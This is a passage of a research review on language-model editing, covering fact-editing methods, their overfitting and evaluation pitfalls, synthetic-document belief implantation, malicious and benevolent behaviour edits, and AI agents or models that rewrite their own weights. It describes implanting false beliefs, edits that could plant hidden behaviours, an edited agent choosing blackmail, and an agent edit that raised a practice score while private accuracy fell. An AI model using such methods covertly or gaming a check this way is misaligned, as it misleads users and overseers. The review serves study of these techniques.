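| AlphaEdit | 94.3 / 39.9 / 54.1 | 6.7 / 6.7 / 15.5 | 32.2 / 18.1 / 17.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.7 / 33.2 / 57.1 | 99.7 / 39.5 / 41.5 | 99.7 / 11.8 / 58.5 |

Fine-tuning was the only one of the three methods that worked reliably on every model. Its weakness was reworded prompts, especially on Qwen2.5-7B, where it got fewer than 12% right. The rewordings in this version of the test put unrelated text before the original prompt. MEMIT and AlphaEdit use random prefixes when calculating an edit, which helps them handle such prompts. Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning overtakes both when it trains with the same kind of prefixes.

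LocFT-BF also scales much further. After 100,000 zsRE edits to Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, it reached 99.8% on the edited questions and 57.6% on rewordings, while the model's general ability score fell only from 64.8 to 62.5. With RLEdit and UltraEdit, two recent hypernetwork-style editors, smaller models lost general ability sharply beyond 20,000 edits. These larger tests still leave out neighbouring facts, where performance drops most even with the best sequential editors.

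Yang and colleagues suggest collecting new facts into small groups to avoid retraining on the whole set for every new fact. This works when the facts don't need to be added immediately.

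## Does an edited model use the new fact as knowledge?

A model edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft can pass the usual tests of efficacy and generalisation just by producing his name when asked who founded the company. A person who learned this as a fact would also draw conclusions from it, such as that Microsoft's founder attended Reed College rather than Harvard, where Bill Gates studied. Researchers call such consequences ripple effects.

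Multi-hop questions test whether an edited model can use the new fact in reasoning. For example, a model might be edited to say that Steve Jobs founded Microsoft. To answer "Which college did the founder of Microsoft attend?", it then has to combine the edited fact with one it already had, that Jobs attended Reed. The edit should not change the model's answers about when Microsoft was founded or who founded Amazon.

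### Why edits overfit

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Overfitting in Large Language Model Editing*, tested edited GPT-J models on all three kinds of question. The inserted answer does not make sense as a reply to any of them (for example, "Steve Jobs" is not the name of a college), so its probability should stay near zero. The table shows average probabilities in percent.

| Question and answer | Unedited | ROME | MEMIT |
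|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-hop: inserted answer | 0.3 | 41.0 | 25.8 |
| Multi-hop: correct answer | 5.2 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
| Something else about the subject: inserted answer | 0.6 | 54.2 | 33.5 |
| Something else about the subject: correct answer | 7.0 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Same relation, other subject: inserted answer | 0.3 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Same relation, other subject: correct answer | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |

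The edits had some ripple effect, since the probability of the correct multi-hop answer more than tripled. After a ROME edit, the correct answer was more probable than the old one in 81% of cases, up from 31%. But in about 65% of cases, the inserted answer was more probable than the correct one. For instance, Reed became more probable relative to Harvard, but the inserted answer, "Steve Jobs", was more probable than either.

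This happens because these methods optimise the value to make the new object likely. Whenever later text mentions Microsoft, the model retrieves that value, which pushes it towards "Steve Jobs" whatever the question is. The last two rows show little damage to other subjects, which are the only ones that CounterFact's specificity questions cover. A fixed link from a name to a response is a defect when the aim is to edit a fact, but it may be enough to create a hidden behaviour.

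Another test is whether an edited model wrongly gives the new answer when the prompt is negated. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested nine editing methods this way on 2,000 facts from each of four datasets. For example, they changed the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then gave the model the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". After MEMIT edits with CounterFact facts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced the new answer for 98.2% of ordinary prompts and 69.4% of negated ones. With zsRE facts, the figures were 95.5% and 87.0%.

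They also edited in the negated sentence, that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, and tested the model on the ordinary prompt. The model still produced "English" in 81.5% of the CounterFact cases. The mechanism predicts this in a left-to-right model, because the key forms at "Darrieux", before the model processes "is" or "is not", so the edit cannot store the "not".

Liu and colleagues conclude that editing works like an adversarial attack, in which a small change exploits a shortcut in the network to force an output. They also conclude that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets, but their results are more mixed. For example, after MEMIT edits on WikiCounterfact, Llama produced the inserted answer for only 6.2% of negated prompts, compared with 77.5% of ordinary ones. The main results also don't include unedited models, which may handle negation badly too.

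### Tests that supply part of the answer

Published success rates near 100% depend partly on how researchers run the tests. Suppose the question is who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, and the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". In the usual test, the model predicts the first token of the answer. The test program then supplies the correct first token, whatever the model predicted, and the model predicts the second. This technique, called teacher forcing, comes from training. A model that starts with the wrong name can still score points for "Conrad" and "Röntgen". The test also stops at the length of the correct answer, so errors the model would have made after that point don't lower its score.

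In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much these conveniences affect test results. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and used edits to correct a model's wrong answers. They made each edit in a fresh copy of the model. The table shows the percentage of successful edits on 3,000 of these questions with Llama-3-8B, as the test becomes more realistic. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above. WISE is a method that stores edits in a side memory.

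| Test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions precede the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 |

ROME's score fell 8 points when the model had to continue from its own words, and another 23 when it also had to decide where to end the answer. Some edited models kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Others gave the right answer and then contradicted it, as in "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Part of the drop comes from failing to stop rather than failing to learn the fact. Without the task instructions, which help a model end its answer, the fine-tuned models scored only 20.2% on the last test.

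The best-known figure from this work is an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama-2-7b-chat, compared with about 96% in earlier reports. That average covers six methods, including GRACE, a memory method that scored 1.2%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%, much better than the average but still far from reliable. On reworded questions, they scored 41.1% and 45.0%. The drop from earlier reports came mainly from the change in testing method rather than the new questions. When Yang and colleagues changed only the way they tested, average success across three models fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

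After 1,000 edits in a row, the average success rate on QAEdit was 9.3%, and ROME's was 0.1% on every model. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit or later methods, which protect earlier edits.

AlphaEdit loses less accuracy without teacher forcing. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, it scored 96.2% on LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with teacher forcing and 78.0% without. The paper then gave the same models a multiple-choice test that listed both the old and new answers and, in some versions, a third option for "uncertain". They chose the new answer much less often than their scores on written answers suggested. One model wrote the edited answer, "DC Universe", when asked directly, but picked its original answer, "New Gods", from the list. The paper calls this surface compliance. Listing the old answer makes a model somewhat more likely to choose it, but a model that had replaced the fact should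 still have rejected it.

A true-or-false test that didn't mention the old answer gave a similar result. Liu and colleagues asked edited models to judge statements such as "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English". After MEMIT edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model produced the new answer for 93.4% of CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the matching statements correctly. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%.

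The old fact often remains in the model after an edit. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that certain attention heads in later layers still carry the original knowledge and help bring it back under some prompts. MLP edits don't change those heads.

### Implanting a belief

All of these experiments insert short facts and check short answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can treat an implanted claim as it treats its genuine knowledge. They define belief depth as the extent to which the model uses the claim in indirectly related tasks, keeps to it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents true statements.

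They wrote 24 false facts at four levels of plausibility:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air |
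| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

Each fact came with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true, including background and consequences. The researchers implanted the facts one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using three methods. The first was prompting, for which another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts and the researchers used the most effective one. The second was AlphaEdit, which confines its changes to directions that ordinary text hardly uses. The third was synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains the model on generated documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that treat the fact as true. For each fact, they mixed 40,000 of these documents with the same number of ordinary web pages.

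One of the false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether the model would apply this claim, the researchers set downstream tasks such as writing code for a smart oven. They asked about causal implications without mentioning the claim, for example what safety rules a commercial bakery needs. They also asked for rough (Fermi) estimates of quantities the claim would change, such as a bakery's oven maintenance budget. A second model judged whether each response fitted the false claim or the truth.

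Prompting and document fine-tuning both did well on these tests, although blatant falsehoods were harder to implant. AlphaEdit did poorly because it often conveyed one aspect of the story but did not produce a coherent belief.

Prompting also failed under pressure. The researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that supported the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the models trained on documents mostly kept to it and, in debate, argued back with details from the invented background. The document-trained models did much worse on some of the blatantly false claims. The one trained on inverse cube gravity used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when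 asked to criticise a text that stated it.

In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made no consistent difference to this persistence. Models switched positions partway through their reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one case, the model mentioned 350°F as common advice but still settled on 450°F. Slocum and colleagues note that current training may not teach models to question their own beliefs.

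The researchers also used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. They trained one to separate true from false statements about general knowledge, then applied it to the implanted claims. After prompting or document fine-tuning, the probe classed most of the false claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The exceptions were again the most blatant falsehoods.

A harder test checked whether any signal could distinguish implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. It used a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, with 20 false and 20 true facts implanted. Probes were trained on these and 20 facts that had not been implanted, and were always tested on a fact left out of the training. The probes caught most of the falsehoods. Among those implanted by training on documents, however, they missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ends and three of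 the five about earlier events. Detecting a falsehood doesn't prove that the model disbelieves it, because a probe can use quirks of the training text. For example, the generated documents contained far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

The experiment shows that AlphaEdit is a poor tool for implanting a narrative, which it wasn't designed to do, but provides less evidence about how deeply it can implant one simple fact. AlphaEdit edits fact triples, so the researchers had to break each story into single-sentence claims. Some fitted this format badly, such as the claim that the 2022 Kansas abortion amendment passed by 52% to 48%. Such a sentence can't connect to the rest of the story without its context, but if the context is included, the key at the end of the subject also reflects the extra words. Adding more rewrites of each claim didn't help consistently. The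 evidence that single-fact edits are shallow comes mainly from the negation, multiple-choice and true-or-false tests.

The successes with events after the training data ends should also be discounted somewhat, because the researchers chose surprising real events. The unedited model often already rated the false version, in which the event never happened, as plausible. Across all the facts, the probability that the unedited model gave the false claim was a good predictor of how well document training implanted it.

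In the most useful experiment for understanding edits, Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied how many different prompts had generated them. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description could repeat the claim when asked directly, but it did much worse on causal implications and Fermi estimates. Performance on these tasks improved as the documents became more diverse. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference. An edit made from one sentence is the extreme case of a narrow training set, so this trend would predict that an edited model recalls the new fact almost perfectly but makes poor use of its consequences, which matches the results for edits.

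The documents used to implant one fact this deeply contain about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate. Belief in the claim typically appeared only after one to five million tokens of training. The method also has a version of the "loud facts" problem. Without the ordinary web pages and a further adjustment to the training, models sometimes brought up the implanted subject in answers about something else.

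### When the model reasons in steps

*Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* challenges the view that classic edits have no useful consequences. Earlier multi-hop tests usually gave the model an unfinished sentence and checked whether its next words were the final answer. People use chat models differently, and a chat model can work through a question before answering.

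The paper applied ROME, MEMIT, MEND and fine-tuning to recent chat models, then asked the edited models multi-hop questions as a user would, with no special prompting. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with the new fact.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
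| ROME | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

Most of the answers behind ROME's average on Qwen3.5-9B scored at the extremes, with 56.7% getting full marks and 24.2% getting zero. Of the edited model's correct answers, 81.3% gave the intermediate fact first. In the Microsoft example, the model would write that Steve Jobs founded the company and then recall where Jobs studied. The edit has to supply only the first step, which is what it does best, and the second comes from the model's existing knowledge.

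The paper gives a theoretical reason not to expect more from the edit itself. Infinitely many models assign the same probability to the edited sentence but behave differently on every other question, so fitting that sentence can't determine which of them the editor produces. That depends on other factors, such as the choice of layer, the details of the optimisation or, in this account, the model's general ability to combine facts.

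This is good evidence that a model can use an edited fact in some kinds of reasoning, but not all. The overfitting also remained in the older completion tests, where Qwen3.5-9B preferred the inserted answer to the correct one for 67% of other questions about the same subject after a ROME edit. Step-by-step reasoning still starts from the subject's name, so it doesn't help with reversed questions, such as which companies Steve Jobs founded. Using a chat model isn't enough either, since Slocum and colleagues also tested one and AlphaEdit still did poorly on indirect implications.

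Edits made from passages show a similar limit. In *Hybrid-Policy Self-Editing for Composable Unstructured Knowledge Editing*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to edit whole passages into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The best method scored 53 on answering a question about a single fact in a passage, largely by reciting the whole passage. The best score for combining facts from different passages was 32.

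In one example, the edits were that Louis XV practised Christian Science and that Ibn Saud founded it. When asked who founded the religion Louis XV practised, a model edited with AnyEdit, a method designed for long texts, wrote about French Catholicism. The answer required both edits, and the model failed at the first step, identifying Louis XV's religion as Christian Science.

### Errors around popular facts

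In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the unwanted changes an update causes, as opposed to ripple effects, which it ought to cause. They built a graph of 432,562 verified facts about 100,015 entities, in which facts are neighbours if they share an entity. They then trained four models on false claims, such as that Lyon is the capital of France, and again asked questions that each model had answered correctly before. They made the updates with LoRA, so the results don't apply directly to locate-and-edit methods.

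The damage reached at least five links from the updated fact. In Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of the correct answers one link away became wrong, as did 75% of those five links away. In all four models, correct answers were more likely to become wrong when the answer was a popular entity, one that many other facts also point to. Updates to popular facts also tended to do wider damage, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B. Confusion between similar names explained little of this.

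The paper describes these errors as spreading through connected facts, but the damage shrank only slowly with distance. In another test, the researchers trained 100 CounterFact updates into Qwen3.5-9B together, and 90% of previously correct answers became wrong, even though they concerned facts that shared no entity with any of the updates. That looks more like general damage from fine-tuning than an error passing from one fact to the next. The damage also varied greatly, and a different set of 100 updates made only 9% of the correct answers wrong in Gemma-4-31B.

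Zhang and colleagues prevented some of the harm by penalising changes in the model's answers to a small set of questions about popular facts unrelated to the updates. On the graph, this reduced the average share of broken answers in Qwen3.5-9B from 79.8% to 68.0%. The same penalty on randomly chosen questions reduced it only to 74.7%.

### Can better algorithms close the gap?

If overfitting comes from the way an editor searches for the value, a better search might prevent it. Learn the Inference, a method proposed in the study that measured overfitting in GPT-J, constrains the edit so that the model's processing at key stages resembles that of the unedited model when the prompt states the new fact. Applied to ROME on GPT-J, it reduced the probability of the inserted answer on multi-hop questions from 41.0% to 11.1%, while the probability of the correct answer stayed near 17%.

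On other questions about the subject, the edited model assigned the correct answer a higher probability than the inserted one in only 28% of cases, up from 7% with plain ROME but below the unedited model's 80%.

Part of the problem may be the learning rate. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* points out that most locate-and-edit methods kept the high learning rate used in ROME and MEMIT, so the search for the value takes very large steps. The resulting vectors are much longer than the model's normal ones, even after the code shortens them. With smaller steps, plain MEMIT produced vectors of normal length and did better than MEMIT with Learn the Inference on every measure in a test on Llama-3.1-8B. If this holds for other models, some of the overfitting reported in the literature comes from the learning rate rather than from editing weights.

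Another approach is to repeat the edit until it works. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, ran MEMIT up to ten times on the same 1,000 facts. On GPT-2 XL, four rounds raised the share of edits whose new answer was the most probable word from 79.0% to 99.7%. When the prompts were reworded, the share rose only from 22.0% to 35.7%, and accuracy on neighbouring subjects fell from 75.0% to 68.7%.

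On Llama 2 7B, a second round broke the model, and the success rate dropped from 91.7% to 14.3%. Including one neighbouring fact in the search for the value reduced unwanted changes by up to 6 points. These tests cover recall and specificity, so they don't show whether stronger edits have better consequences. The overfitting results give some reason to doubt that they do, because each extra round pushes the model further toward the same answer.

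Liu and colleagues' method, HPSE, uses two versions of the same model, one with the new passage in its prompt and one without. The version without the passage writes a response, and training moves its predictions towards those of the version that has the passage. The model therefore learns to use the fact in its own words instead of memorising the passage.

On its own, this didn't work consistently. The new facts were so unfamiliar that the responses often wandered off topic, leaving little to correct. HPSE therefore lets the version with the passage supply a word whenever that version's prediction is confident and the two versions disagree strongly. These interventions become rarer as training proceeds. Liu and colleagues report that this improved results with two editors on four models. But HPSE requires training by gradient descent, so it can't simply replace the direct formula that makes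 ROME and MEMIT distinctive.

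## What can edits usefully change besides facts?

A locate-and-edit method needs a key that the model produces whenever the edit should apply, and a value that leads to the desired response. For a fact, the key comes from the subject and the value from the object, but ROME's formula does not require this, so researchers have tried other keys and values.

| Use | In place of the subject | In place of the object |
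|---|---|---|
| Removing private data | a person's name | a refusal, or no particular answer |
| Reducing toxic output | a harmful request | a safe reply |
| Correcting common sense | a short statement | "true" or "false" |
| Changing a moral judgement | an action | a word such as "accountability" |
| Changing an agent's conduct | a scenario | a course of action |

### Private data and toxic output

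A memorised phone number fits the fact-triple format, with a person as the subject and the digits as the object, but the aim is to remove the old answer without a correct new one to replace it. An editor can lower the probability of the digits, train the model to decline the question, or disable the neurons that help produce the answer. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) took the last approach in *DEPN*. They scored neurons by how much each contributed to private text and set the activations of the highest-scoring ones to zero, which reduced leakage without noticeably harming the model's performance.

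Suppressing an answer doesn't necessarily delete it. In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used ordinary facts as stand-ins for private ones and tried to extract them from GPT-J after edits meant to delete them. Their attacks recovered the answer 38% of the time, either by reading the model's intermediate states or by rewording the question. An attack counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in a short list of candidates. This is a reasonable standard for a phone number, since an attacker can try several. They found no defence that worked against every attack. Similarly, in the retraining tests described earlier, many supposedly removed sports facts came back.

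Toxic output fits the format less well, because requests that should be refused can't be identified by a subject's name. DINM, a method from *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), instead compares the model's internal states for a safe and an unsafe reply to the same harmful request, and picks the layer where they differ most. It then fine-tunes that layer for a few steps to make the safe reply more likely, with a penalty to preserve the model's answer to an unrelated question.

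DINM, a method from Wang and colleagues, locates the weights to change, as other locate-and-edit methods do, but changes them through training instead of a direct formula. Training on one example also reduced harmful replies to other requests, with limited effect on general performance. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training may only suppress the activity of the weights that produce toxic text, whereas DINM changes those weights to some extent.

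### Common sense and moral judgements

Common sense raises a different problem, because many questions have several right answers. An apple can be red or green but not transparent, so overwriting one colour with another makes little sense. In *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023) instead edited the model's judgement of a whole statement.

Standard MEMIT did poorly at correcting plausibility judgements. It computes its key at the subject's last token, so an edit at "apple" would push the model towards the same verdict on almost any claim about apples. The researchers therefore also tried editing at the verb and the object, where attention has brought in information from earlier words, and changed how they selected layers. On two sets of plausibility judgements, the edited GPT-2 models had F1 scores about 11 points higher than the best fine-tuned models.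 F1 penalises both false alarms and misses.

*CounterMoral* applies editing to moral judgements. Each of its more than 1,200 records has an action, a verb and a judgement, and covers one of four ethical theories: deontology, care ethics, virtue ethics or utilitarianism. One edit changes "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates accountability" to "Confessing to a mistake demonstrates self-incrimination". The edits are deliberately odd, on the reasoning that a method that can overturn a conventional judgement should also be able to make the milder corrections people would want.

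The table shows the percentage of prompts for which GPT-2 XL gave the new judgement, over 1,200 edits. Fine-tuning here changes a single layer.

| Method | Original prompt | Verb reworded | Action reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 63 | 18 | 16 |
| LoRA | 100 | 93 | 86 |
| ROME | 100 | 79 | 27 |
| SERAC (external memory) | 100 | 73 | 75 |
| IKE (prompt) | 100 | 57 | 81 |

ROME handles a new verb but mostly fails when the action is reworded, because the prompt then no longer contains the phrase that supplied the key. LoRA did best on both kinds of rewording. *CounterMoral* suggests that models may spread moral reasoning across more of their weights than they do facts, but the results don't establish this, because a key tied to one phrase would fail on other phrases wherever the model stored the judgement.

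### Why a behaviour is harder to edit than a fact

An update built from one description of cheating may miss the others. Almost any text about the Space Needle contains one of its few names, but a prompt can describe cheating without using the word. It might mention "copying a classmate's answers" or "notes up a sleeve", or tell a story in which nobody calls it cheating. These descriptions end in different tokens and produce different keys.

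A behavior such as honesty is also harder to specify as a target than a fact is. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME searches for a value that makes the word "Paris" likely. Honesty is a property of many possible replies, which may have no words in common. A researcher has to choose one reply to stand for all of them, and the search then makes that particular wording more likely. Edited facts already tend to appear in answers to unrelated questions about the same subject, and the chosen reply could do the same.

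Specificity is the hardest to measure. For a fact, CounterFact tests it with prompts about neighbouring subjects, which the edit shouldn't affect. But if an edit changes how a model judges cheating in an exam, copying homework could be a related case that the edit should cover or a neighbour that it should leave alone, and only the person making the edit can decide which.

*CounterMoral* shows how little a standard test can reveal about edits to moral judgements. Its original specificity measure gave every method the same score. The replacement measured how much the probability of a judgement changed on neighbouring prompts, and the average change was below 0.003 for every method. This may mean the edits were precise, or only that the tested words were improbable on those prompts before and after editing.

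### Behavior Editing

Behavior Editing, the most ambitious attempt to edit conduct, aims to steer agents (language models that act on a user's behalf) towards or away from ethical conduct (Huang, Tan and colleagues, *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, AAAI 2026).

They define two kinds of edit. In the first, the subject is a scenario and the object is what the agent would do in it. In their example, an agent playing a security guard who witnesses shoplifting first says it would apprehend the shoplifter and contact the authorities. After a malicious edit, it says it would blackmail the shoplifter. In an example of a benevolent edit, an agent playing a soldier ordered to attack a sniper near civilians first says it would throw a grenade, and after the edit says it would stop the threat without endangering innocent people. In the second kind of edit, the subject is an action and the object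 is a moral judgement of it, much as in *CounterMoral*.

The BehaviorBench benchmark has 1,001 scenarios from ten datasets, in three tiers. The easiest tier tests whether a model recognises everyday social norms. The middle tier mostly has cases with a fairly clear answer, and the hardest has dilemmas. Only 201 scenarios offer a choice of actions, so the other 800 test judgements rather than conduct.

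The main weight-editing results cover five open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion weights: Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen3. Huang and colleagues compared ROME, a restricted form of fine-tuning called FT-M, and in-context editing, which puts the desired behaviour in the prompt. ROME and FT-M most reliably moved answers in the intended direction, whether good or harmful, while in-context editing had more varied results. In the paper's longer version, *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword* (2025), MEMIT, LoRA and the memory method GRACE were about as effective.

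The wording of the questions probably helped ROME. The researchers had GPT-4.1 shorten each scenario to a phrase, such as "discussing group project contributions", and then required the open question to repeat that phrase exactly, so the question contains the words from which an edit can take its key. High efficacy under these conditions doesn't show that an edit would work when the same situation is described differently, which is where ROME failed in *CounterMoral*.

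Another 24 models, 20 of them proprietary, were edited only through the prompt. Benevolent prompts worked much better than malicious ones, partly because these models often resist instructions to behave unethically. Claude 3.7, o1 and o3 resisted more than the older Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. These results are weak evidence of how those models would respond to changed weights, because a weight edit adds no instruction for the model to refuse. On the five smaller models, both benevolent and malicious weight edits worked.

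Huang and colleagues then tested whether one edit changes a model's answers in other scenarios. They found broad shifts in moral accuracy, the share of scenarios in which a model gives the answer labelled as right. ROME and FT-M again had more effect than prompting. Judgements about justice and virtue shifted most easily, while those based on duties were more stable.

They present the broad shift as a second capability, alongside precise control of a single scenario. But their definition of a successful edit requires the model to answer every other input as before, so a broad shift is a failure of specificity, even when it is an improvement. Someone who corrects an agent's answer about shoplifting would also want to know which of its other answers had changed.

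Tests of general ability don't reveal such a shift. In the longer version, Llama 3 8B scored 62.2% on the yes-or-no test BoolQ before editing, 61.8% after malicious ROME edits and 61.0% after benevolent ones. Its scores on factual questions, mathematics and textual inference changed by less than one point. The mathematics score, 99.6% before editing, is implausibly high for this model, so that test may not have worked properly. The other three still suggest that an agent can lose much of its moral accuracy while its scores on ordinary benchmarks barely change.

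The paper's central warning is that the method can be used for harm as well as for good. A benevolent and a malicious edit use the same calculation and differ only in the sentence chosen as the object. Which edits count as benevolent depends on the benchmark's labels. In one dilemma, a family asks a doctor to end the life of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak. The benchmark labels refusal as the good action, though many people would disagree.

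All of these tests use written questions and answers. They show that an edit can change a model's answers about how it would behave, but they don't measure how an edited agent acts over a long task with real tools.

### AI agents that edit weights

The editors described so far follow a procedure that a person designed. In November 2026, researchers at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory had an AI model work out the weights itself, an approach they call weight-space programming. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote all 20,486 weights of a small network that plays a version of the video game Breakout, in a single reply and without running any code. The network scored 517, while a network of the same design scored 25 after 500 million steps of reinforcement learning.

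The MIT group also had an agent edit Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model. Changing about 0.016% of the weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. In *Edits Without Abilities*, Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026) attribute most of that gain to stopping repetitive loops. The unedited model fell into these loops and hit the length limit in 93% of its answers, and the edit let it finish. Similar edits to Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops, barely changed its score.

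Hennara and colleagues tested whether an agent could do more than this. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had the weights of the same Qwen model, which also handles images, and could run it only a limited number of times. The agent made two attempts at each of six tasks, and the researchers graded its edits on private test sets.

The edits mostly changed how the model wrote its output rather than what it could read. In English handwriting, the word error rate fell from 0.35 to 0.20, largely because the agent had detected that the reference answers put a space before punctuation. The character error rate barely changed. In printed English documents, where the unedited model often used the wrong output format, the character error rate fell from 0.67 to 0.36. No edit enabled the model to read Arabic handwriting.

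The edits made the model worse at mathematical reasoning. The practice test cut off replies at 256 tokens, and about two thirds of the model's replies hit that limit. The agent raised the practice score by making the model more concise, but accuracy on harder private questions fell from 24.8% to 19.9% in one run and 17.1% in the other.

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) removed the stronger outside editor and had the model edit itself. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. In each session, the model received its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and could write code to read and replace its own weights. It could request 20 runs of itself to inspect its internal states or compare its answers with and without an edit. The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model couldn't train itself.

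In one session, the 27-billion-weight model found that most of its failures were answers that never finished. It averaged its internal states at layer 8 over 20 finished answers and over 20 unfinished ones, and took the direction $u$, of length one, from the first average to the second. It then removed 5% of that direction from the two matrices through which the layer writes its output:

$$W' = W - 0.05\,uu^\top W$$

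Accuracy on 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

A second set of sessions produced larger gains. In these, the software checked each finished edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In the first eight sessions, the model withdrew five edits and submitted three. Two of the submitted edits clearly helped, by 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The better one raised a single setting by the same amount in every linear-attention layer, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. So this gain, like the MIT group's, came at least partly from helping the model finish its answers.

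In Fan and colleagues' study, each session started from the original weights, so the edits didn't build on one another. The steady improvement they describe in the model from session to session came from replacing one edit with a better one.

They also tested whether the 27-billion-weight model could repair a damaged copy of itself. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in the copy with strong noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values in the copy were corrupt, compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most about 162 in the others. The model then capped the extreme weights in the damaged matrix and, as a precaution, in 19 others.

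This restored accuracy to 33.0%. Capping only the damaged matrix would have restored it to 55.0%, so the precaution undid much of the benefit. The repair also raised accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2% on six image tests that were not used in the session. But the damage was unusually easy to spot. Noise less than a third as strong barely affected the model's accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence about subtler faults.

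The smaller models all failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, and the 4- and 9-billion-weight models added random noise to their own weights and could no longer answer. Fan and colleagues conclude that models' ability to edit their own weights emerges with scale, but each smaller model had only one session per task, which is weak evidence for the size at which that ability emerges.

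The self-edit at layer 8 is a rank-one update, like ROME's, but it has a different effect. For any key $q$, the new output is

$$W'q = Wq - 0.05\,u\,(u^\top Wq)$$

The edit shrinks the part of the output along $u$ by 5% for every input. This suits a tendency to ramble better than ROME's update would, because rambling can appear in any answer. ROME's update targets one key, which suits a fact about one subject.

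The larger difference is who makes the choices. With ROME, a researcher specifies the new answer and the layer, and a fixed procedure computes the weight change. In Fan and colleagues' sessions, the model chose which failure to address, where to intervene and what kind of change to make, and it could drop an edit that did badly in its tests. This makes the method more flexible but less predictable, since two sessions with the same instructions can produce entirely different edits. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, in which a model writes its own training data and instructions but, by contrast, ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights.

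Agents can also give a model abilities it lacks if they are allowed to add components as well as adjust existing ones. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write new attention heads and MLP neurons into the layers of two small models. A gate keeps each group of components at exactly zero unless the prompt matches a particular task format.

The agent wrote a multiplication module for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct while running the model only on numbers of up to six digits. The module was exact on every test problem of up to 20 digits. At the lengths the unedited model couldn't handle, a LoRA trained on the same practice material got 1.3% right. With modules for multiplication and six reasoning tasks, the model's score on a broad reasoning benchmark rose from 19.95 to 41.05, compared with about 35 for a 7-billion-weight model from the same family. The whole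 gain came from those six tasks, since scores on the benchmark's other 18 stayed the same.

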